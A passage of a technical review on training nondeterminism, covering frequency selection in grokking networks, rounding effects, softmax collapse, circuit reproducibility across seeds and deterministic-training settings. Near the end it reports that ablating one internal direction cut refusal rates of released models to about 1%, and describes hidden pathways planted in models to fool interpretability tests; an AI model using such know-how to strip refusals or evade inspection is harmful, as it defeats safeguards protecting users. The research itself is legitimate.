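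The correlation of 0.446 is hard to translate into shared frequencies, and it does not by itself show that different seeds prefer the same ones. A modulus of 31 leaves only 15 distinct frequencies, and the networks needed the strongest 6.7 of them, on average, to keep 95% of their accuracy. If two networks each used seven equally strong frequencies chosen at random, the Fourier parts of their logits would have an average correlation of 7/15, or 0.47. This is not directly comparable with 0.446, because the real networks weighted their frequencies unequally and the Fourier pattern explained only 57% of the variation in their logits. A larger modulus such as 113 would give a clearer test because chance overlap would be much rarer.

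Other properties barely depended on the seed. Sager and colleagues used the size of each neuron's outgoing weights to measure how many neurons took part in the computation. With the Adam optimizer, the effective number was about 154 of 256, with little variation between seeds. It rose to 254 when they rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in the layer. The seed may therefore determine which frequencies a network uses, while the optimizer determines how many neurons carry them.

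### When the data order selects the frequency

Different seeds sometimes lead to the same frequencies. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 9,973, using 300,000 pairs, or 0.3% of all possible pairs. In one experiment, the program sorted the pairs by *a* mod 99 and then by *a*, and presented them in this order in every epoch.

LeDoux repeated the experiment with six seeds, each giving different initial weights and a different random selection of training pairs. The strongest frequency in the embedding was 101 in all six runs, including one in which the network never fully generalized and stalled at a test accuracy of 20 to 25%.

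The sorting rule explains the number. Within each group, the value of a rises in steps of 99. A wave of frequency 101 advances 101 × 99/9,973 ≈ 1.003 turns at each step, so it returns almost exactly to its previous position. Examples close together in the sequence therefore lie at nearly the same point on this wave, and successive updates can push the weights in a consistent direction. In the run LeDoux analyzed in detail, 101 was already the strongest frequency after three epochs, although the network took 487 epochs to reach 99.5% test accuracy. By then, its 14 strongest frequencies all belonged to the series LeDoux had predicted from 101.

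With one random order reused in every epoch, the strongest frequency was at first 2,205 and later 3,234. With a new random order in each epoch, as is usual, the network memorized the training pairs but had reached a test accuracy of only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. Its weights showed almost no concentration on particular frequencies.

These results come from a preprint by one independent researcher and concern only the strongest frequency. They are still a clear exception to the idea that the initial weights alone determine the frequencies. Sorting by the remainder on division by 99 breaks the renaming symmetry strongly, because renaming the numbers would also change the order. Data order has no such influence when every step uses all the training pairs, as in the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, because it then affects only the rounding. It also doesn't distinguish same-seed reruns, which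 share both their data order and their initial weights.

### Comparing frequency sets

To test whether two runs learned the same frequencies, researchers need a measure of how much two sets have in common. A simple one is the Jaccard overlap, the number of elements in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no frequencies in common. Two sets of five that share two frequencies contain eight different frequencies in total, so their overlap is 2/8, or 0.25.

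The overlap means little without knowing what chance would produce. For two sets of five drawn at random from 56 frequencies, the average is about 0.05:

| Frequencies shared | Jaccard overlap | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.007% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 3.8 million |

The result also depends on the rule for deciding which frequencies count. The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' network had six strong frequencies, but only five mattered later in the network. If one analyst counted all six and another counted five, the network's overlap with itself would be five of six, or 0.83. A comparison therefore needs one rule for all runs, preferably based on which frequencies the network needs for its answers.

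#### The missing experiment

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no comparison of the frequency sets of same-seed GPU reruns. The search did not cover code repositories or forum posts, which may contain one. The closest experiments are the paired runs in which Ootani varied only the number of processor threads. But Ootani deliberately measured the logits in a way that works for any algorithm, so the results do not show which frequencies the networks used.

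The claim that rounding alone can change which frequencies a network learns is therefore an inference from indirect evidence. Rounding differences grow in many other kinds of training, and in Ootani's runs they changed whether some networks generalized. But the research on frequency selection ties these frequencies to initial weights and data order, which same-seed reruns share.

A direct test would be inexpensive, because the networks are small:

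1. Train the transformer of Nanda and colleagues from several seeds with the same training pairs, and rerun each seed many times on one type of GPU without deterministic settings.
2. Check that the final weights of same-seed reruns differ. The embedding gradients could vary, because each number appears about 68 times among the training pairs. If the program handles the embedding as an ordinary matrix multiplication, however, the reruns may match bit for bit and reveal nothing about the effect of rounding.
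3. Find each network's frequency set by a fixed rule, and calculate the Jaccard overlap for pairs with the same seed and for pairs with different seeds.
4. Repeat some runs with deterministic computation. Unchanged reruns should be identical, and reruns in which one initial weight differs by a single bit would show the effect of a known perturbation.

If the initial weights determine which frequencies the network learns, the average overlap should be close to 1 for same-seed pairs and close to 0.05 for different-seed pairs, or somewhat higher for the latter if the shared training data favors certain frequencies. If rounding differences grow enough to change the frequencies the initial weights favored, the two averages should be similar. If the result falls in between, researchers could use weights saved throughout training to see whether reruns diverge before or after one set of frequencies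 becomes dominant.

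## Rounding and whether a network generalizes at all

Some networks trained on modular addition fit the training pairs but keep failing on the others. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani trained one small transformer from many seeds and changed only how the hardware carried out the arithmetic, to test whether rounding alone can decide if a network generalizes.

### The same seeds under different arithmetic

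The task was addition modulo 10, which has only 100 possible pairs of digits. Ootani fine-tuned a public transformer checkpoint with 11,856 weights. Its model card, *Glimmer-1-Base*, describes it as an experimental language model trained on 500,000 tokens of educational web text. Every run began from these weights rather than random ones, so runs with different seeds differed in their training pairs and batch order. Ootani counted a run as generalizing if its best accuracy on the held-out pairs reached 70%.

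The first experiment trained the model from 300 seeds with 1, 4 and 16 processor threads. Runs with 4 and 16 threads matched exactly for every seed, so the differences between one thread and four must come from the order of additions.

The second experiment compared a CPU with a GPU on 100 seeds. Ootani turned off TF32, a GPU setting that reduces the precision of numbers before multiplying them, so that both devices computed in full float32. This experiment used a weight decay of 0.1 instead of 0.01, which makes the model generalize much more often.

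| Outcome | One thread, then four | CPU, then GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized both times | 53 | 76 |
| Generalized only the first time | 21 | 10 |
| Generalized only the second time | 28 | 9 |
| Failed both times | 198 | 5 |
| Total number of seeds | 300 | 100 |

Going from one thread to four changed the outcome for 49 seeds, or 16%. With seed 57, the best accuracy fell from 80% to 0%, and with seed 132 it rose from 25% to 100%. The average change, in either direction, was 17 percentage points. Going from CPU to GPU changed the outcome for 19 seeds.

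Almost none of this shows in the totals. The model generalized for 74 seeds with one thread and 81 with four. It generalized for 86 seeds on the CPU and 85 on the GPU.

### Which seeds generalize, and how many

Ootani compared the totals with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired outcomes. The test ignores seeds with the same outcome both times, since they favor neither condition. If the number of threads had no effect on the overall rate, each of the 49 remaining seeds would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 is

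p = 2 × Σᵢ₌₀²¹ C(49, i) / 2⁴⁹ ≈ 0.39

where C(49, i) is the number of ways to choose i seeds from 49. Chance alone would therefore produce such a split 39% of the time. For the CPU and GPU, the split was 10 to 9, which is as even as 19 seeds allow, so p = 1.

A high p-value does not prove that the rates are equal. Ootani's 95% confidence interval for the thread experiment runs from 6.9 percentage points in favor of four threads to 2.2 points in favor of one. For the device experiment, it runs from 7.8 points in favor of the GPU to 9.8 points in favor of the CPU. These intervals rule out a large shift in either experiment but not one of a few points. Ootani concludes that rounding changes which seeds generalize but has no detectable effect on how many do.

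Weight decay had a far larger effect than the threads or devices did. The model generalized in 27% of runs with a weight decay of 0.01, in 90% with 0.1 and in none with 1.0, though the last two figures come from only ten seeds each.

Keeping the same seed made the outcome much more predictable across thread counts, but perhaps only slightly more predictable across devices. Of the 74 seeds that generalized with one thread, 72% also generalized with four, compared with 12% of the seeds that failed with one. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about 115 seeds would have changed outcome, but only 49 did. Between the CPU and GPU, 19 seeds changed, not far below the roughly 25 expected if the outcomes were unrelated. The device comparison is rough because only 14 seeds failed on the CPU.

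The number of changed outcomes also depends on the 70% threshold. Across thresholds of 60%, 70% and 80%, it ranged from 45 to 62 of 300 for the threads and from 8 to 23 of 100 for the devices. In the weight-decay experiments, 20 of the 100 pairs were held out for testing. If the paired experiments used the same split, each correct answer would add five points to accuracy, and a run with 14 correct answers would count as generalizing but one with 13 would not. Some of the changed outcomes may therefore reflect small differences in accuracy. The totals for the CPU and GPU did not differ significantly at any of the three thresholds.

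### Three conclusions that did not survive

Ootani describes three striking results from the same project, all of which later runs overturned. In one, changing the number of threads seemed to reduce generalization from 95% to 55%. In another, using a GPU seemed to reduce it from 95% to 45%. The paper calls these percentages rates, but it also says that each result came from one seed, so they are presumably test accuracies.

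Across 300 seeds, changes of this size were common in both directions, and neither the thread count nor the device had a detectable effect on the overall rate. Without those runs, either of the earlier results could easily have led to an explanation of why some hardware is bad for grokking.

In the third result, the model generalized in none of ten runs, which looked like a limit on what it could learn, but it did generalize once Ootani raised the weight decay. Ootani attributes all three mistakes to the choice of seed. That explanation does not fit this case well, because all ten runs gave the same result. They all used the same weight decay, so more seeds would not have exposed the problem.

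The amount of training data can create the same impression. On a harder task, (a × b + c × d) mod 10, the model was run ten times at each of two weight decays with 160 examples and never generalized. With roughly 800 to 2,000 examples, it generalized in two to four runs out of ten.

### How far the result extends

A single author ran these experiments on one very small model, with no modulus larger than 10. Ootani leaves open whether the same sensitivity exists in larger models, where rounding differences might average out over many more weights.

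Starting from a fixed checkpoint also makes the experiments unusual. Kwok and colleagues found that networks already trained on another task are usually less sensitive to small changes, but this checkpoint had been trained on very little text and scored about as well as guessing on a multiple-choice science test. The results do not show whether a network starting from random weights would be more or less sensitive.

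They also do not connect the changed outcomes to the competition between frequencies. Ootani trained 42 networks on addition modulo 7 and 42 on addition modulo 10, and measured how strongly the correct answer's logit concentrated on one frequency. Networks with more concentrated logits generalized better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.65. But the correct answers follow a periodic pattern, so an accurate network will show periodic logits whatever method it uses. In the embeddings, where the Fourier solution of Nanda and colleagues should be visible, concentration was almost unrelated to generalization.

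Ootani suggests that the generalizing solution lies in a shallow basin that training can narrowly enter or miss. The changed outcomes are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because they show accuracy, not the loss surface.

Both experiments changed the numerical environment, so neither measures run-to-run nondeterminism. The CPU–GPU comparison mixes any variation between GPU runs with the effect of switching devices. The outcome could plausibly change in similar ways between same-seed GPU runs, but only repeating such runs would show how often.

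### Softmax collapse

Rounding can also change how many networks generalize if it causes the same error in every run. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) identified such an error and named it softmax collapse. It occurs in the loss function, where softmax converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing the result by the sum of these exponentials over all answers.

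Let m be the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others, or more exactly the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. The probability of the correct answer is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is

L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

As the network becomes more confident, the margin m grows and e⁻ᵐ shrinks. Once e⁻ᵐ falls below the unit roundoff, adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. This happens at a margin of about 5.5 in bfloat16, 16.6 in float32 and 36.7 in float64 (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026, *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*).

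In their example, the logits are 9, −9 and −9, and the first answer is correct, so the margin is 18 − ln 2, or about 17.3. In exact arithmetic, the gradient is about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct logit and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the others, so the three add up to zero. In float32, the standard calculation rounds both the loss and the correct logit's gradient to zero, but the other two gradients remain. Training therefore keeps lowering the wrong logits but stops raising the correct one.

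Networks reach such margins because, once they classify every training example correctly, scaling up all the logits lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient then points largely in this direction. Weight decay opposes this growth by pulling the weights toward zero, which may be one reason grokking often requires weight decay.

Their main experiments trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when softmax collapse set in, which happened earlier in float32 than in float64. When the network trained on only 40% of the pairs, collapse set in before test accuracy improved at all. The researchers also took a network that was generalizing and removed the correct answer's gradient from epoch 6,000 onward, which also stopped learning.

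Replacing softmax with StableMax, a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially, allowed the network to generalize from the same 40% of the pairs without weight decay. However, StableMax also changes the loss, so this experiment alone does not prove that rounding had prevented generalization.

Barron and colleagues provide a cleaner test by computing the ordinary loss more accurately. The standard formula for the correct logit's gradient is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1. They use −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is equal in exact arithmetic but keeps the small term from being rounded away. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, average test accuracy over five seeds was 94% with the standard float32 version and 100% with the corrected one. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the two versions rose together to 61%. The standard version then hit the float32 limit and fell to 23%, while the corrected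 one continued to 85%.

Softmax collapse always removes the same part of the gradient, unlike the rounding differences in Ootani's runs. Those came from reordering sums, which can move a result up or down, and their effects on generalization roughly canceled across many seeds. Fixing the order of additions would not prevent softmax collapse, because it would also occur in a repeatable run. Ootani used float32 throughout the paired experiments, and the limit on the margin was the same on both sides of each comparison.

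#### When the error helps

The error does not always harm generalization. Networks trained for a long time with Adam sometimes show sudden spikes in the loss, known as slingshots. Prieto and colleagues left open whether softmax collapse causes them. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that it did in their experiments, where calculating only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes.

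In their explanation, gradients that no longer add up to zero shift the average of the output weights and the average of the values that feed into them. Each shift reinforces the other, so both averages grow exponentially until the margin of some examples drops back below the limit. The gradient for those examples' correct answers then abruptly reappears. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which has been tiny, so the next step is far too large. In a typical spike, the weights moved about 50 times as far as in the previous epoch, and the loss returned to the level of random guessing.

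On division modulo 97, test accuracy rose at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spikes move the network to a region of the loss surface where it can resume learning. Barron and colleagues propose that the benefit depends on the network's design. If a network normalizes its values just before the output layer and has no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights without changing the logits. Later updates are then smaller relative to the weights, as if the learning rate had been reduced. In the networks where Barron and colleagues compared the two calculations, the spikes slowed or reversed generalization.

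Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in large-scale training, but softmax collapse still occurs for individual tokens. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million weights and found a loss of exactly zero for about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step. Many of these tokens were highly predictable, such as the last part of "example.org". Greater precision did not stabilize this model. After 100,000 steps, its average logit was 183 when the loss was computed in float32 and 498 when it was computed in float64.

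## What a finding from one trained network can establish

Interpretability researchers usually study networks after training has finished, and many study only one. If rerunning the same configuration can produce a different network, some of their findings may hold only for the run they studied. How much this matters depends on what they claim.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds with waves of five frequencies, including 42. A researcher could cite that network as evidence for four different claims:

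| Claim | Example | If a rerun gives a different network | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This network contains this circuit | This transformer adds with these five waves | Still true | Tests on the network itself |
| This configuration produces it | Running the program again gives the same five waves | False, or true only some of the time | Same-seed reruns |
| Networks trained on this task produce it | Transformers learn modular addition with waves | Still plausible if the new network also uses waves | Many seeds, and other architectures and settings |
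| Its details are characteristic | Frequency 42 is special for addition modulo 113 | Doubtful if the detail changes | The same detail in many runs, more often than chance predicts |

Rerunning the training cannot falsify a claim about one trained network, because the claim concerns a fixed list of weights that anyone with the file can examine. One run is enough to settle a claim about the training program if reruns always match bit for bit, but only for that numerical environment. Ootani's paired runs show that changing only the number of processor threads can change the outcome.

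The third claim is often what makes a finding interesting, but one network supports it only weakly. It shows that training can produce the circuit, not how often it does. If only 5% of runs produced the circuit, a researcher who trained one network would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finding it, so a single positive result rules out only rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. It rules out even less if the researcher trained several networks and chose the clearest. One network can do more to disprove a general claim, since a single network that uses the pizza algorithm shows that not every network uses the clock algorithm.

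Even the first claim can fail. Researchers often test a circuit by changing some of a network's internal values and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. But the change may produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models answer those prompts as before.

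Liu and Chen then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in a model's internal values until swapping the values along it between two prompts also swaps the answers. One task was to choose between "he" and "she". When the hidden pathways caused unusual activity in individual units, 81 to 100% of the successful swaps worked mainly through those pathways. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions showed signs of working through such pathways. However, the test detected at most 2.6% of cases in which a hidden pathway was used but every unit stayed within its normal range, so it could have missed cases like these.

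### Two papers on modular addition

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the two networks without attention, both trained with seed 0, share two frequencies. The paper interprets this as a sign of a common solution. Even an overlap too large to be due to chance would not show that the networks solve the task in the same way.

A clock network and a pizza network could have the same frequencies but combine them differently. The paper's transformer has different frequencies, but this does not show that it found a different solution, because renaming the numbers changes a network's frequencies without changing its method.

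The strong concentration of each embedding on a few frequencies is better evidence for a common method. The five strongest frequencies held about 75% of the total in each of the networks without attention and 98.5% in the transformer. The paper calls such concentration universal among networks that grok, and suggests that attention makes it stronger. That suggestion rests on one transformer, which also had a different optimizer and a much higher weight decay than the networks it was compared with. The stronger concentration could therefore come from attention, the optimizer, the weight decay, or chance differences between runs.

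Another experiment in the same paper shows that a few runs can be misleading. It measured the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, for a transformer and a network without attention. With three seeds, the average delays were similar, at 24,000 steps for the transformer and 25,333 for the other network. With five seeds at the same settings, the transformer's average delay was almost twice as long, at 50,800 steps compared with 26,800.

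*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) measures how closely the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed follows the ideal Fourier solution. That solution multiplies two complex numbers at each frequency, which adds their angles. If one number moves around a tiny circle while the other stays fixed, the product also moves around a circle. In the trained network, the product generally moves around an ellipse.

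Their measure of this distortion is 0 for a perfect circle and has a median of 1 for a certain kind of random map. For the five frequencies the network uses, the medians ranged from 0.30 to 0.45. Fuentes and colleagues then trained six networks with new seeds and measured the five strongest frequencies in each. Of the 30 medians, 22 fell in the same range and four exceeded 0.90.

The typical amount of distortion recurred, but the frequencies varied. Fuentes and colleagues warn that the same frequency number in two runs does not identify the same learned object. Their published list of frequencies supports the warning. Among the 15 pairs of networks, eight share no frequency, six share one and one shares two. The average Jaccard overlap is 0.06, close to the 0.05 expected from random choice. One network's frequencies would therefore have been a poor guide to the next network's.

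The distortion result has exceptions, some of which may come from how the researchers chose the frequencies. They ranked frequencies by strength in the embedding, which does not always match their effect on the answers. For example, frequency 31 is present in the original network's embedding but has little effect later, and its median distortion was 1.22. Some of the four medians above 0.90 may belong to similar frequencies.

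Fuentes and colleagues also studied when the distortion falls during training, but in only one run. By epoch 2,400, at least 74% of the fall had occurred for four of the five frequencies. At that point, the five frequencies explained only 2.8% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 97% at epoch 40,000. This shows that the distortion can fall before the circuit forms. The six additional networks do not show whether it usually does, because the researchers measured them only late in training.

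### Circuits and features in language models

Language models trained with different seeds also differ in their details. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared five models that an earlier project had trained with the same GPT-2 small architecture and recipe but different seeds. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

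The researchers looked for the attention heads that carry the answer. A head is one of several units in an attention layer that work in parallel, each combining information from different tokens in its own way. These models have 144 heads. The test had three steps:

1. Run the model on a second prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John".
2. Run it on the original prompt, but replace the outputs of a few heads at the last token with their outputs from the second prompt.
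3. Count the replacement as a success if the model now prefers "John".

He and colleagues define the size of the circuit as the smallest number of heads for which the replacement succeeds in more than a chosen share of cases. With the threshold at 90%, each of the five models needed two heads. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was good enough, and it was a different pair every time:

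| Seed | Task accuracy | Sufficient pair (layer.head) | Success rate of the pair | Heads needed at a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 99.2% | 8.4 and 10.10 | 96.3% | 2 |
| 49 | 98.9% | 8.0 and 10.7 | 90.7% | 3 |
| 81 | 99.7% | 8.7 and 10.5 | 97.5% | 2 |
| 343 | 99.5% | 8.6 and 10.0 | 90.5% | 3 |
| 777 | 99.8% | 8.7 and 9.0 | 95.6% | 2 |

The models differ less than their head numbers suggest. The order of heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of neurons, so head 8.4 in one model could have the same function as head 8.0 in another. Two of the models use head 8.7, but sharing that number does not make them more alike.

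In every pair, one head is in layer 8 and the other is in layer 9 or 10. A pair drawn at random from all 144 heads would include exactly one from layer 8 only 15% of the time, though this comparison is rough because some layers may be more likely than others to carry the answer. A researcher who had studied only one of these models would have been right to expect a small circuit in the later layers of the others, but wrong to expect the same head numbers. The replacements show which heads carry the answer, but not whether they compute it the same way in each model.

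The number of heads depends on the threshold too. The pairs for seeds 49 and 343 barely pass at 90%, and both models need a third head at 95%. In one of the five models, the number needed at 95% rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while task accuracy stayed above 97%. Two checkpoints of one run can therefore differ by one head, just as two seeds can. OpenAI's own GPT-2 small needs three heads at 90%, but OpenAI trained it separately, so the difference may not come from the seed.

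He and colleagues measured the spread more clearly in 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The networks learned to report whether the number of ones read so far was odd, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, ten needed two of their six hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Studying only one of these networks would have given the correct circuit size for that network, but would not have shown how often the others differed.

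Other researchers describe language models in terms of features instead of heads. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal values from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and ideally it corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a grammatical form. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, only about 30% appeared with both seeds.

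The language model was the same each time, so retraining it cannot explain the difference. A feature that one autoencoder finds may describe the model accurately, but the full dictionary is not a unique list of the model's parts. A researcher who compared two retrained language models using one autoencoder for each would see variation from both the language models and the autoencoders.

### Variation in the analysis

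Several other choices, including the choice of prompts, can change the result of an analysis while the network stays fixed. Méloux and colleagues (2025), as described in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), treated the discovery of a circuit as a statistical estimate. When they paraphrased the prompts that defined the behavior, the circuits found by a common automated method changed markedly.

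The number of prompts matters as well. Researchers often measure the success rate of many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and accept a claim if any candidate passes the threshold. The more candidates they test, the more likely one is to pass by luck. He et al. applied this method to claims that were false because the best candidate's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. The method accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

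Rounding can also affect a finding from one trained network. Liu and Chen reran one of their GPT-2 experiments with the same code and settings on a different GPU. The experiment tested detectors meant to recognize when an intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case of such success above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. One detector's score fell from 0.72 to 0.51, and the number of successes that depended on the planted pathway fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853.

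Liu and Chen did not retrain GPT-2 between the two experiments. They attribute the change to two steps of the analysis, the training of the search direction and a matrix decomposition, which came out differently on the new hardware. The test therefore measures how a new numerical environment affects the analysis, but not how much the scores would vary between reruns on the same GPU. Because of the result, Liu and Chen report averages over many experiments rather than relying on single ones.

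Anani and colleagues propose a remedy for the dependence on examples. Their procedure deletes a random selection of the examples, runs the usual search for a circuit on the rest, and repeats this many times. It keeps a component if the search includes it in more than a share τ of the repetitions, and excludes it if the search leaves it out equally often. Otherwise, the procedure makes no decision about the component. If each example has a probability p of deletion, the decisions for the remaining components hold, with high confidence, for any change of up to

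r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for instance, r is 5. A researcher could add, remove or replace any five examples without changing those decisions.

The procedure also tends to remove accidental parts of a circuit. In an image classifier's circuit for the African crocodile, it kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out an unstable one that responds to birds. The certified circuits in language models had up to 80% fewer connections than the usual ones and were at least as accurate. But Anani and colleagues guarantee stability only for changes to the examples, with the model held fixed, so rerunning the training could produce a network without the certified circuit.

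Repeating the analysis on one fixed network gives a baseline for comparing networks. Suppose two analyses of the same network agree on 60% of a circuit's components. If analyses of two retrained networks also agree on 60%, their disagreement is not evidence that retraining changed the circuit.

### How far to generalize

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that interpretability research lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model should hold for another. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, comparing them across different seeds of Pythia, a public family of language models. The heads developed similarly in different seeds, but their positions in the network were less consistent. A claim about when such heads appear would therefore be more likely to hold for another seed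 than a claim about where they are.

Many large language models have no second training run with a different seed to compare. Few researchers could pay for another full run just to check a circuit. If journals required several seeds for every finding, they would exclude work on many of the models that people use.

One reply is that researchers can easily narrow their claim from language models in general to the one model they studied. They can then test the broader claim on smaller models that have already been trained with several seeds, as He and colleagues did. But this requires generalizing across sizes instead of across seeds, which may be no safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, He and colleagues found that recalling a country's capital takes exactly two heads in the model with 1.5 billion weights but three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion. With only one model of each size, they could not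 tell whether the size or the training run caused the difference.

Studying one network closely is also useful because it can give other researchers a specific mechanism to look for, even if nobody yet knows how common it is. Fuentes and colleagues could measure the Fourier computation in six new networks because Nanda and colleagues had first worked out what one network computes. A shallow survey of many networks might have missed the mechanism.

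A study of a model in public use is about that one network. A company can test whether its model's refusals depend on one internal direction without knowing what another seed would have produced. He and colleagues tested this in five released models that refused between 65% and 91% of a set of harmful requests. Removing one direction from each model's internal values lowered the refusal rate to at most 1.4%. Between 120 and 200 interventions per model were enough to establish that such a direction exists, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the claim.

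Some claims about a single model are much harder to establish than others. A researcher can show that a few heads are enough for a task by finding one set that works, but showing that no smaller set would do requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all the pairs of heads in one model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

A finding from one trained network applies to every copy of its weights, but a retrained version may need a new test. Chang and colleagues found that repeating pretraining had a much larger effect on which prompts a model refused than repeating only post-training did. They did not examine the mechanism behind the refusals, so a company that repeated pretraining would have to check whether refusal in the new model still depends on a single direction.

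## Making training bitwise deterministic, and its cost

For a rerun to produce the same network, down to its circuits, every operation has to return the same bits in both runs. On one kind of hardware, a few software settings are often enough. Getting the same bits from different kinds of hardware is harder and can make training several times slower.

### Settings in PyTorch

Besides setting the seeds, a PyTorch user can remove four sources of variation:

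| Setting | What it removes |
|---|---|
| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | Operations known to vary between runs. PyTorch uses a deterministic version or, if it has none, stops with an error |
| `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | Timing tests that can select a different convolution algorithm in each run |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | Changes in the working memory that cuBLAS uses, which can alter its results when several streams of work run at once |
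| A seeded generator and `worker_init_fn` in the data loader | Differences in shuffling and in the random changes that worker processes make to examples |

Turning off the timing tests is not enough, because cuDNN may still select a nondeterministic convolution algorithm. The first setting in the table also prevents this, switches two of PyTorch's fast attention implementations to a deterministic backward pass, and disables a third that does not have one yet.

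With `warn_only=True`, the setting gives warnings instead of errors. According to PyTorch, the fast attention implementations then print one warning and continue with their usual nondeterministic calculation. A program can therefore request deterministic algorithms and still give different results from run to run.

These settings apply to one PyTorch release on one platform. Yang and colleagues explain that even a driver update can change the result, because the driver sometimes translates a program into machine code when loading it.

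To check whether the settings worked, a researcher can train twice and compare hashes of the final weights. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and changing a single bit of the data almost always changes the hash. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports matching hashes for classifiers trained on each of three sets of medical images. Besides the settings in the table, Shkolnikov loaded the data with a single thread and seeded the augmentation separately for each epoch.

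Comparing training logs is a weaker check than comparing weights, because the printed losses can still match after the weights have diverged, as they did in the reruns by Chang and colleagues. Matching initial weights also do not show that the trained weights will match. Shkolnikov found the same hash for the initial weights on four types of GPU, but claims identical trained weights only for repeated runs on the same hardware.

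### Fixing the order of additions

A deterministic kernel can still divide a sum among many GPU cores, as long as it combines their partial sums in a fixed order. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on two of DeepSeek's large language models, describes several ways to do this. For example, in the backward pass of attention, each core accumulates its contributions in a separate area of memory, and the software then adds the results in a fixed order.

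One matrix multiplication in these models produces only 24 values per token, so for small batches the software has to split each sum to keep the GPU busy. It stores the partial sums separately, and a later kernel adds them in order.

DeepSeek's models also contain experts, parts of the network that each process only some of the tokens. When several GPUs send data to the same place, each token's position in memory can depend on which GPU writes first. DeepSeek's engineers fix the token order in advance and give each sending GPU its own area of memory.

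DeepSeek also made its kernels batch-invariant, so a token's result does not depend on its position in the batch. Pretraining, post-training and inference can therefore produce bitwise identical results even though their batches differ. This required DeepSeek to replace cuBLAS with its own matrix library and avoid split sums in most cases. The report describes the performance overhead as minimal but gives no overall figure.

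In principle, fixing the order of additions need not reduce parallelism, because many additions in a fixed tree can run at the same time. Yang and colleagues built such trees into the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. In tests on two types of GPU, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of their speed when the compiler was free to choose the order.

#### Scheduling the attention backward pass

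FlashAttention-3, a recent version of the attention software described earlier, has a deterministic mode in which the cores take turns adding to each query's gradient, so a core that finishes early has to wait. Qiang and colleagues found that this mode reduced backward-pass throughput by up to 37.9%. They attribute most of the slowdown to a poor match between the order of the work and the order of the additions, and developed DASH to improve that match.

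Suppose that each of four cores holds one block of keys and works through query blocks 1 to 4 in the same order. All four finish their contributions to block 1 at about the same time, but they can add them only one after another. DASH instead starts each core at a different query block:

| Core | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
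| 2 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 1 |
| 3 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 2 |
| 4 | Block 4 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |

At every step, each of the four cores adds to a different block, so none has to wait. The order of additions to each block is still fixed. Block 1, for example, always receives contributions from cores 1, 4, 3 and 2, in that order.

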